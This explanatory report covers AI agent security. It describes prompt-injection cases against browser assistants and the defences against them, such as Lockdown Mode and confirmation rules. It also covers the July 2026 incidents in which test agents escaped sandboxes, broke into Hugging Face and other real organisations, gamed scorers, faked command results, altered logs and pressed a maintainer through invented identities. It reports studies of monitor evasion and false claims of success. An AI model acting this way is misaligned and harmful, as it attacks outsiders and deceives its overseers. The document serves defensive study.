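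Slow corruption is harder to reverse than a sudden deletion. If a faulty update overwrites a few addresses each day and nobody notices for two weeks, a seven-day history no longer includes a correct copy. Even with a longer history, restoring an old version also discards the valid orders and registrations that arrived since. Replit lets users inspect earlier data before restoring anything, which helps them copy back individual records. Automated checks may also miss the corruption. A query that counts rows, like Grigorev's, can show that a backup opens but not that its contents are true, so it would not have detected that Lemkin's 4,000 people were fictional.

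Owners may also misjudge what a credential can reach. On Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database's address and password, so both apps used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026. An app can still connect to an outside database through a credential the user has added, and Replit's separation of its own databases does not limit what that credential can reach. Before giving an agent a token, the owner can use it to try a forbidden deletion on a disposable database and check that the deletion fails.

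## Browser and desktop assistants: turning risky features off

A browser assistant opens web pages, fills in forms and clicks buttons, often on sites where the user has an account. A desktop assistant does similar work with the user's files and apps. A sandbox on the user's computer does little to protect online accounts, because they are on other companies' servers. Vendors therefore limit these assistants largely by turning features off and asking the user before certain actions.

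Turning a feature off gives firm protection, but the user loses its benefits. ChatGPT's strictest setting disables features in this way, and it is off by default. OpenAI's newest personal agents, called Dots, can browse, use connected accounts and buy things, and their owners rely mostly on being asked for approval at the right moment.

### Signed-in accounts and untrusted pages

Suppose the consultant who installed OpenClaw now uses an assistant in a browser that is signed in to her email. She asks it to find a hotel near a client's office. One hotel's page contains hidden instructions to find the client's contract in her email and forward it to a stranger. If the assistant follows them, it does so on the mail provider's site. No file on her laptop changes, so a file sandbox would not stop it. A list of approved web addresses would not help much either, because it would have to include the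 mail provider.

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* warns that an agent signed in to websites may see files and account settings as well as email, and may share the files or change the settings.

Hostile text can also look like an ordinary work request. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reports that attackers have added social engineering as models have become harder to fool with crude commands. Its example is a friendly email about a company restructuring that lists several routine tasks, including looking up an employee's name and address. A busy person might well approve that step if the assistant asked for permission.

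An assistant can leak data even if it only reads web pages and never sends a message. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a page sends the site the full address requested, and that sites commonly log these addresses. An address can include private text, so an assistant that opens one supplied by an attacker may reveal the consultant's data just by loading the page. Loading an image can leak data in the same way.

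### How Lockdown Mode closes the exits

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that blocks many of the routes through which data can leak. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for business, education and healthcare plans. OpenAI intended it for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users did not need it. In June the company began extending it to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

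According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page as of early December 2026, the setting has these effects:

| Feature | What Lockdown Mode does | Exit it closes or narrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web browsing | Limits ChatGPT to stored copies of pages | A request to an attacker's site with private text in the address |
| Images from the web | Stops ChatGPT from fetching them | The same kind of request, sent when an image loads |
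| Deep research and agent mode | Turns both off | Long runs of browsing, and actions on live sites |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Stops users from approving network access for generated code | An upload by the code |
| File downloads | Stops ChatGPT from downloading files to analyse | A request to the server that holds the file |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | Blocks live access and changes that conflict with its protections | Messages or edits that an attacker could read |

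Restricting browsing to stored pages can keep data from an attacker even when the model follows a prompt injection. Suppose ChatGPT reads the hidden text on a stored copy of the hotel page and tries to open the attacker's address with part of the contract attached. OpenAI looks for that address among its stored pages and sends nothing to the attacker's server. However, the consultant's search results may be out of date or missing, which is a serious drawback when she wants tonight's room prices.

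The block works even if no model recognises the attack. Willison (2026) considers this the setting's main strength, since a sufficiently devious attack can also fool an AI system that judges requests. He also argues that blocking the ways data can leave reduces the assistant's usefulness less than removing its access to private data or to untrusted text.

### What Lockdown Mode leaves open

Lockdown Mode protects the confidentiality of the consultant's data much better than the accuracy of her results, because hostile instructions can still enter the conversation. If she uploads a supplier's proposal with hidden text, the text could make ChatGPT recommend that supplier. OpenAI gives wrong answers of this kind as an example of a remaining risk.

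Connected apps are the largest gap in Lockdown Mode's protection of company accounts. On a personal account, the mode automatically blocks app actions that conflict with it, and shopping agents and ChatGPT's personal finance feature are unavailable. In a workspace run by administrators, it does not automatically turn off every app, because some essential work depends on them. Administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow.

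OpenAI advises considering who could see the result of each action. It recommends against using any untrusted apps, and against letting trusted apps make changes that an attacker might be able to see. For example, ChatGPT could copy a client's details into a shared document that people outside the company can open. Read-only access to a trusted app is safer because it changes nothing, but it still gives ChatGPT sensitive material that could leak through another app.

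Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex. This matters mainly to people who have turned on network access for Codex's local commands, which are offline by default. The help page mentions agent mode and shopping agents but not Dots, so Lockdown Mode may not restrict a dot.

Users can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This is sensible for a search that involves nothing private, and it probably keeps some people from abandoning the setting altogether. But Lockdown Mode doesn't change how ChatGPT's memory works, so a client's name saved to memory from a protected chat may be available in an unprotected one.

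Willison infers from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI comes close to agreeing in *Elevated Risk labels*, which acknowledges that some network features carry risks that "aren't yet fully addressed" by the industry's protections. The company marks those features with a label that warns users but does not block anything, and it plans to remove each label once its protections are good enough.

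### Windows agents and the single switch

By contrast, Microsoft left the first desktop agents in Windows 11 off by default. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), published in October, describes Copilot Actions, a feature that lets an agent work with the user's apps and files. Users must turn on a setting for experimental agent features before they can use it. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a gradual rollout to Windows Insiders, the company's volunteer testers, starting in November 2025.

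According to *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, a guide that repeats Microsoft's text, only an administrator can turn on the setting, but this turns it on for everyone who uses the computer.

When someone turns the feature on, Microsoft gives each agent a separate workspace and its own standard Windows account, an idea similar to the separate users in Codex's Windows sandbox. Windows can then distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's and give the agent less access.

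In the first preview, though, Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) found that turning on the setting still let agents read and change files in personal folders, including Desktop and Downloads, where many people keep nearly everything. Windows Sandbox, by comparison, has no access to personal files.

Keeping a feature off by default protects everyone who never opens the settings, and they lost little at that stage because the agents were new and experimental. For someone who turns the feature on, the agent's separate Windows account and the limits on which folders it can open matter much more. The separate account has no effect on websites, however. If the user signs the agent in to her email, the mail provider sees her login, whichever Windows account the browser is using.

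### Site permissions in Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT's browser

Claude in Chrome, originally called Claude for Chrome, is an extension that works in the user's own browser, including on sites where they are already signed in. Anthropic offers three permission modes. In Manual, Claude asks before each action. In Auto, it checks each action for safety, blocks those it considers unsafe and sometimes asks the user. In Skip, it acts without asking or checking.

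Users can also allow or refuse access to particular sites. When Anthropic began testing the extension with customers in August 2025, it blocked whole categories as well, including financial services, adult content and pirated material. Blocking a category is a firmer limit than a prompt, because a hidden instruction can't make the agent open a bank's site that is blocked. But email has to stay unblocked because many people want an assistant for it, and email often contains enough to reset the passwords of other accounts.

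Anthropic's tests from that period show why it wanted such limits. In August 2025, it reported that attacks on the extension succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new protections and 11.2% with them. By November, the rate was about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, even when the attacker could try repeatedly.

Claude has become better at resisting attacks since then, though the later results, such as those from Gray Swan's benchmark, come from other settings. The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.7 is 5–6% after 100 attempts and much lower after one. The 100-attempt rate matters more for a browser, because a browser may open dozens of pages in one task, and an attacker could have written any of them. OpenAI's guides to Lockdown Mode and its browser don't include attack success rates, so users can't compare the two companies' products on this measure.

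ChatGPT's cloud browser reduces risk by running on a remote computer, without the cookies, saved passwords or open sessions in the user's own browser, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It therefore starts with no access to her accounts, and she adds them one at a time. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens each new site. She can instead let ChatGPT judge the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against.

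Permission for a site, such as an entry on Cowork's allowlist, lets the agent do anything the user could do there. OpenAI therefore separates permission to open a site from approval of important actions on it.

When a site requires a login, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user enters her password in a form that the main model can't see. This protects the password, but the account is still exposed because the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires. The user can end the session early by clearing the site's cookies.

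### What Dots do without asking

A dot is an assistant in ChatGPT that keeps working between chats. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) says each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its owner connects. At first, a personal account needed the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to the $20 Plus plan, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

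Dots are harder to contain than an ordinary browser assistant because the owner is often absent. OpenAI's examples include a dot that notices a price rise on an internet bill and looks for a better deal. To do this, it must read the owner's bills and strangers' web pages without being asked each time.

The confirmations a user can expect depend on the action. Some of the rules below come from OpenAI's general guides to ChatGPT's browser and connected apps.

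| Action | What happens by default |
| --- | --- |
| Opening a new website | ChatGPT asks |
| Signing in with a saved password | The dot asks once, then stays signed in until the session expires |
| Making a booking or payment | The dot is designed to ask |
| Paying through ChatGPT Wallet | The owner must pass a security check for every purchase |
| Changing a password or transferring money | The owner has to do it herself |
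| Low-risk actions in a connected app | ChatGPT goes ahead, unless another policy overrides this |
| Sending an email through a connected app | ChatGPT may ask or refuse, depending on the settings and the risk |

The rules for passwords and transfers come from Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's help pages. The rules for connected apps come from OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

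Email is the least certain entry. OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that "may require additional review", which doesn't promise that ChatGPT will ask every time. For tasks on websites in the desktop app, OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* states that ChatGPT asks before it sends messages, deletes data, makes purchases, changes account permissions or shares personal information. An owner who wants the same certainty for her connected email can choose "Always ask" for that account, if the option is available. ChatGPT will then also ask before reading her mail, which could soon become tiresome. A middle setting lets it read freely but makes it ask before any change.

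Purchases have stronger protection. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that agents can pay without access to the user's card details. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) adds that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. A hidden instruction on a web page can't complete that check, but it might still lead the agent to propose the wrong item or a dishonest shop, so the user has to read the details before approving.

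The Wallet is available only to Plus and Pro subscribers in the US, as Keverenge reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). Elsewhere, if a dot is signed in to a shop that already has the owner's card, the owner presumably relies on the ordinary confirmation in the chat, which works only if the dot detects that it is about to make a purchase. OpenAI also runs a separate check before a dot acts, and owners can write their own rules for it. The company expects to let users delegate more of the buying over time, so it may stop requiring a check on every purchase.

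Keverenge also reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. The consultant could then use the dot without giving it access to her own mailbox, just as she could by giving OpenClaw a separate account. But strangers could email the dot directly unless OpenAI restricts who can write to it.

Some of the damage could be hard to find afterwards. Owners can check what a dot has done in its activity view, but Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that users can't currently view, change or delete a dot's individual memories. If a hostile instruction ended up in a dot's memory, the owner could pause or delete the whole dot but could not remove that one entry.

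Individuals have to create a dot before it can do anything, but dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. An administrator who has not yet decided which accounts dots may use therefore has to act to keep them out. Microsoft's default for its Windows agents was much more cautious, though those agents were an early preview and dots were a finished product.

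### Rules on secure defaults

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to supply products in a secure default configuration and to let users restore that configuration, unless a manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a custom-made product. As adopted in 2024, the law applies this requirement from 11 December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Manufacturers must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and serious incidents from 11 September 2026.

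The law covers hardware and software that people can connect to a device or network, along with any remote processing the product needs to function. It probably covers a desktop assistant or browser extension sold in the EU, but probably not a service that people use only through a website, so the same agent could fall under different rules depending on how people reach it. Products on sale before December 2027 have to meet the requirement only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them later.

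The Act does not list which features of an AI agent must be off. The manufacturer has to assess the risks and choose a configuration appropriate to those risks. OpenAI could argue that a dot that asks before every payment is secure by default, and a regulator could reply that its access to email is still not restricted enough. Until regulators or technical standards settle such questions, the law gives vendors a reason to justify their defaults but does not require anything like Lockdown Mode.

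The 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies is more specific about agents but only advisory. According to a summary by KnowDepot, it recommends giving agents the fewest permissions they need and having a person approve high-impact actions. KnowDepot suggests requiring approval for actions the user couldn't undo if a hidden instruction had caused them, such as sending an email, but not for easily reversed ones, such as saving a draft.

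A dot with access to a whole mailbox, a calendar and several shops fits poorly with the advice on permissions, even if it asks before each purchase. An organisation could follow the advice more closely by connecting one account at a time and starting with read-only access. Neither vendors nor customers are required to follow it.

### What users give up

Jungco, in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users*, notes that Lockdown Mode removes the features people use for research and automation, and suggests that organisations decide when staff should use it. How much this matters depends heavily on the task. The consultant can still upload a confidential contract for ChatGPT to summarise and lose almost nothing, but she can't have it book her a hotel.

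OpenAI's announcements don't say how many people have turned on Lockdown Mode. The share is probably small, because the company tells most of ChatGPT's roughly 1.2 billion weekly users that they don't need it. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code also suggest that few people would keep such a setting on, since many developers loosened checks that got in their way. So if Lockdown Mode were the default for everyone, most people would probably turn it off, including some who handle confidential work.

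A narrower default would preserve more of the assistant's usefulness. OpenAI could keep browsing on and have ChatGPT ask before sending any email from a connected account, as it already does for messages sent through websites in the desktop app. Most people send so few emails through an assistant that they could read each one. The consultant's dot could still compare hotels and draft the booking request while she slept, but it would need her approval in the morning to send it.

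## The July 2026 incidents in cybersecurity test environments

Coding agents and browser assistants reach the public with several protections around the model. Before release, laboratories remove some of these protections to test how capable the model would be in a cyberattack. The test environment then has to contain an agent whose task is to break into something.

In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each discovered that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or organisations. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's agents used an internet connection that should have been closed, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

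### Why laboratories remove safeguards

Released models usually run with classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers and block prohibited work such as writing malicious software. A cybersecurity test with the classifiers on would partly measure the classifiers. Laboratories want to know what the model itself can do, to help decide how strong its safeguards must be. In its first disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had left its production classifiers off to estimate the models' maximum capability. It had also made the models less likely to refuse.

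A common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. An automatic reviewer that blocked every attack would make the exercise pointless, so protection depends more on the sandbox and network limits. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that removing the safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

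Some protections can stay on without distorting the measurement. A monitor that stops a run when the agent contacts an outside system doesn't make the agent worse at attacking the practice machine. None of the three organisations had such a monitor running during these tests.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, a virtual computer in the cloud, without direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most agents were also meant to work separately. The company had left one opening, an internally hosted service with its own internet connection, from which agents could install software packages. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

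The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

From 10 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data and credentials for services such as the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. By 19 July they had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.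 OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

#### How many agents took part, and why

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, jointly investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5%.

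The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they had joined. The most common reason was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick or tamper with it. Other agents were looking for the solution to a particular task, or for credentials that the group could share.

Within four hours of setting up the board, the agents found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the days of hacking that followed did not raise their scores.

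Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. This did little to protect Hugging Face, because one agent's discovery was available to every other agent on the board. A model that rarely breaks the rules can still cause serious harm if 1,200 copies share what they find.

The agents also interfered with the records of their own work. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent deliberately produced false command results, though the false results the investigators saw were obvious tests. Agents altered some logs they could reach, but the investigators did not see them change the main record. Logs are much more useful after an incident if the agent cannot write to them.

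According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of METR's opening statement, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week, and took no payment. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the company's safeguards or the extent of the break-in, so OpenAI's own account is still the main evidence on both.

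#### Warnings and unused safeguards

OpenAI had warning signs well before July. The first message appeared on 12 May, during training, and in late May an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the next warning did not know how significant these signs were.

That warning came on 4 July, when heavy use by the agents crashed the package service. The security team blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. OpenAI then resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, because the rebuilt service still had its own internet connection and other flaws they could exploit.

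Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and the company connected the two events on 20 July.

OpenAI had not applied several of its usual safeguards to these tests, including its automatic reviewer and the monitor that checks agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct. In a test built after the incident, running a model with the standard ChatGPT harness and instructions could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

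Both results probably overstate somewhat how well the safeguards work. OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, and the next incident may look different. The results still suggest that OpenAI could have avoided much of the damage with tools it already had.

### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs of internet access. It found three incidents, all in environments built by Irregular, a company that designs cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, so Claude could reach it without breaking out of the test environment.

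In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs it extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued anyway.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used its credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped after concluding that the company was real.

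The models used weak passwords and other basic weaknesses, and none of the attacks needed an unknown flaw. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic had not noticed them either, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

Anthropic published a longer assessment on 9 September, after finding a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during another of Irregular's tests. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The runs in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had hours to intervene.

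In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In the September assessment, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own account. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

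The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because the model continued the attack in most replays. A test environment therefore can't depend on the agent noticing that a boundary is missing.

Irregular's mistake affected more than one customer. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models, which had also been told it had no internet access, had exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Laboratories that outsource their tests depend on the supplier's settings, so one wrong setting can affect models from several laboratories at once.

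### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI wanted its agents to work under conditions close to those of a human attacker, so it let them download tools from the open internet. It also turned off the developers' classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations, 19 in total. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in one run. Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, took the other 17 in the remaining nine.

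In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on an alert person.

The virtual machines around the agents worked as intended, and no agent tried to break into AISI's other systems. But the machines did not protect outsiders, because AISI had permitted the connection that the agents used. According to OpenAI's account, the prompt listed the practice networks and named some systems as off limits, but did not explain what the agents could do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made it seem that the agents could complete the task only by going beyond its scope.

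AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff ended every run within about an hour of the alert. They had no monitor designed to follow the test itself, and such a monitor might have stopped the agent sooner.

### A software flaw, a wrong setting and a wide permission

The three causes need different precautions.

| Test | Internet access the testers intended | How agents reached outsiders | Would a connection check beforehand have caught it? |
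| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Package installation only, through an internal service | Unknown flaws in that service | Probably not |
| Irregular's exercises with Anthropic and OpenAI models | None | A wrong setting left the internet open | Yes |
| AISI's practice networks | Open access, for downloading tools | The permission covered far more than downloads | No, because the connection was intended |

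A wrong setting is the easiest of these problems to find, because someone can try to contact an outside address from the test environment before each test and confirm that the attempt fails. The same check works for a coding agent's sandbox.

This check would not have exposed the flaws in OpenAI's package service. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and the service presumably looked normal until an agent attacked it. A second boundary protects better against unknown flaws. If the package service had held a fixed set of packages and had no internet connection, an agent that took it over would still have been offline.

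AISI's network, like Cowork's allowlist, worked as configured but permitted too much. Someone has to review such permissions whenever a more capable model arrives. AISI admits it accepted the risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

### Changes to the test environments

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests while it added protections. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, says the company had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the environment's configuration. Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation.

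Organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

- By default, the sandbox has no internet access except to the model's own API, and the keys for that API stay outside it. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester first has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, offline and under close supervision, and confirms that the exercise has a solution.
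- The prompt states which targets and actions are permitted. It tells the model not to use the internet, instead of asserting that there is no connection.
- A live monitor follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if it goes out of scope.

The rule about wording addresses one of the mistakes in the July cases. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas a statement that there is no internet becomes false, and a model may then treat real websites as part of the game.

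In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort that included blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and reducing the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. Anthropic says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. It is now also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A review of recent internal tests found that models had taken advantage of some misconfigured sandboxes, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

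OpenAI is redesigning its research network so that taking over one service should not be enough to reach the internet. It now requires agents' reasoning to be monitored in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

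AISI used to grant internet access by default in these tests, but now requires a reason for it. It is also adding narrower network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

Anthropic tested whether its safeguards would have stopped its three main incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents and knew what to look for. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the reviewer in auto mode would have blocked two.

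Another set of monitors, which read the agent's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because they judged from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. This supports the decision to withhold the agent's explanations from Claude Code's reviewer, and is a reason for OpenAI not to rely too heavily on its own monitoring of reasoning.

### Independent reviews

Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the company's four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company later gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its own staff. These terms are much broader than those of the six-day investigation at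 OpenAI. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was separate and lighter, and was based on that report alone.

AISI also planned a review by METR, which runs its own agent tests. On 31 August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of those tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

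### What carries over to ordinary products

The agents in these incidents differed from an ordinary user's agent in several ways. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, and the agents that drove the attack used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. The tasks called for hacking, some may have had no solution, and the usual safeguards were off. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The incidents are therefore almost no help in estimating how often a coding agent would attack a stranger's server while fixing a developer's test.

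Milder versions of the behaviour also occur in other work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases where Claude got around limits in its web-fetching tool or reached data that required a token or a fee. In other cases, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones.

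In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe attempts to evade monitoring in around 2% and severe misreporting of success in about as many. In some of these sessions, agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. These actions are much less serious than breaking into another company, but they happened during everyday programming, as did the PocketOS deletion.

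Tests can also exaggerate the risk. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. Their behavior seemed to depend more on what they thought the test was measuring than on whether they knew they were being tested.

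In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. If awareness explains much of the improvement, the improvement may not carry over to real work.

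The results for containment are easier to apply, because a model can use an open connection whatever its reasons. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models, given routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox's rules, reduced that rate by up to 96%. A company that gives its coding agents a private package service should therefore check what that service can reach.

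Some customers also work under conditions closer to those of the tests. Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, and at the end of August it was still developing containment practices for those partners.

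## How repairs to the model, the code and the design compare with containment

Containment leaves an agent's faults in place, but developers can repair some of them. A code patch removes a known fault, training makes bad behaviour rarer, and a redesign can make some bad outcomes impossible if certain assumptions hold. Prompt injection is the hardest fault to repair. No patch removes it, training has reduced it greatly but not eliminated it, and the redesigns that prevent its worst effects also prevent some useful work.

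### Faults that a patch can remove

Patches work best on faults in ordinary code, and users rarely lose any features.

However, a patch covers only the fault its author understood, which helps explain why similar flaws kept appearing in Claude Code. Containment software needs patches too, as Cowork's did after the leak through an approved address.

With prompt injection, no particular line of code is wrong, which leaves training and redesign.

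### How much training has reduced prompt injection

Anthropic's models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. In late 2025, a single strong attack in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Anthropic reports far lower rates for Claude Opus 4.7, roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100.

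Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time. The measured 5–6% is lower, perhaps because no attempt works on some targets, or because 0.1% is a rounded figure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, gives newer results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a different Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose the attacks from public competitions because they had worked against several models. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

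| Model | Gray Swan benchmark | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 |

Opus 4.7's row can't be compared directly with the others because the attacks and the number of attempts differ. On the newer benchmark, Fable 5.1 did clearly better than Fable 5 and much better than other companies' models. The best of those had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

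An attack success rate also depends as much on the attacks used as on the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results. Other changes in the test may explain some of the rise, but a company that had planned around 2.0% would have been too optimistic.

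### A stronger attacker and an older model

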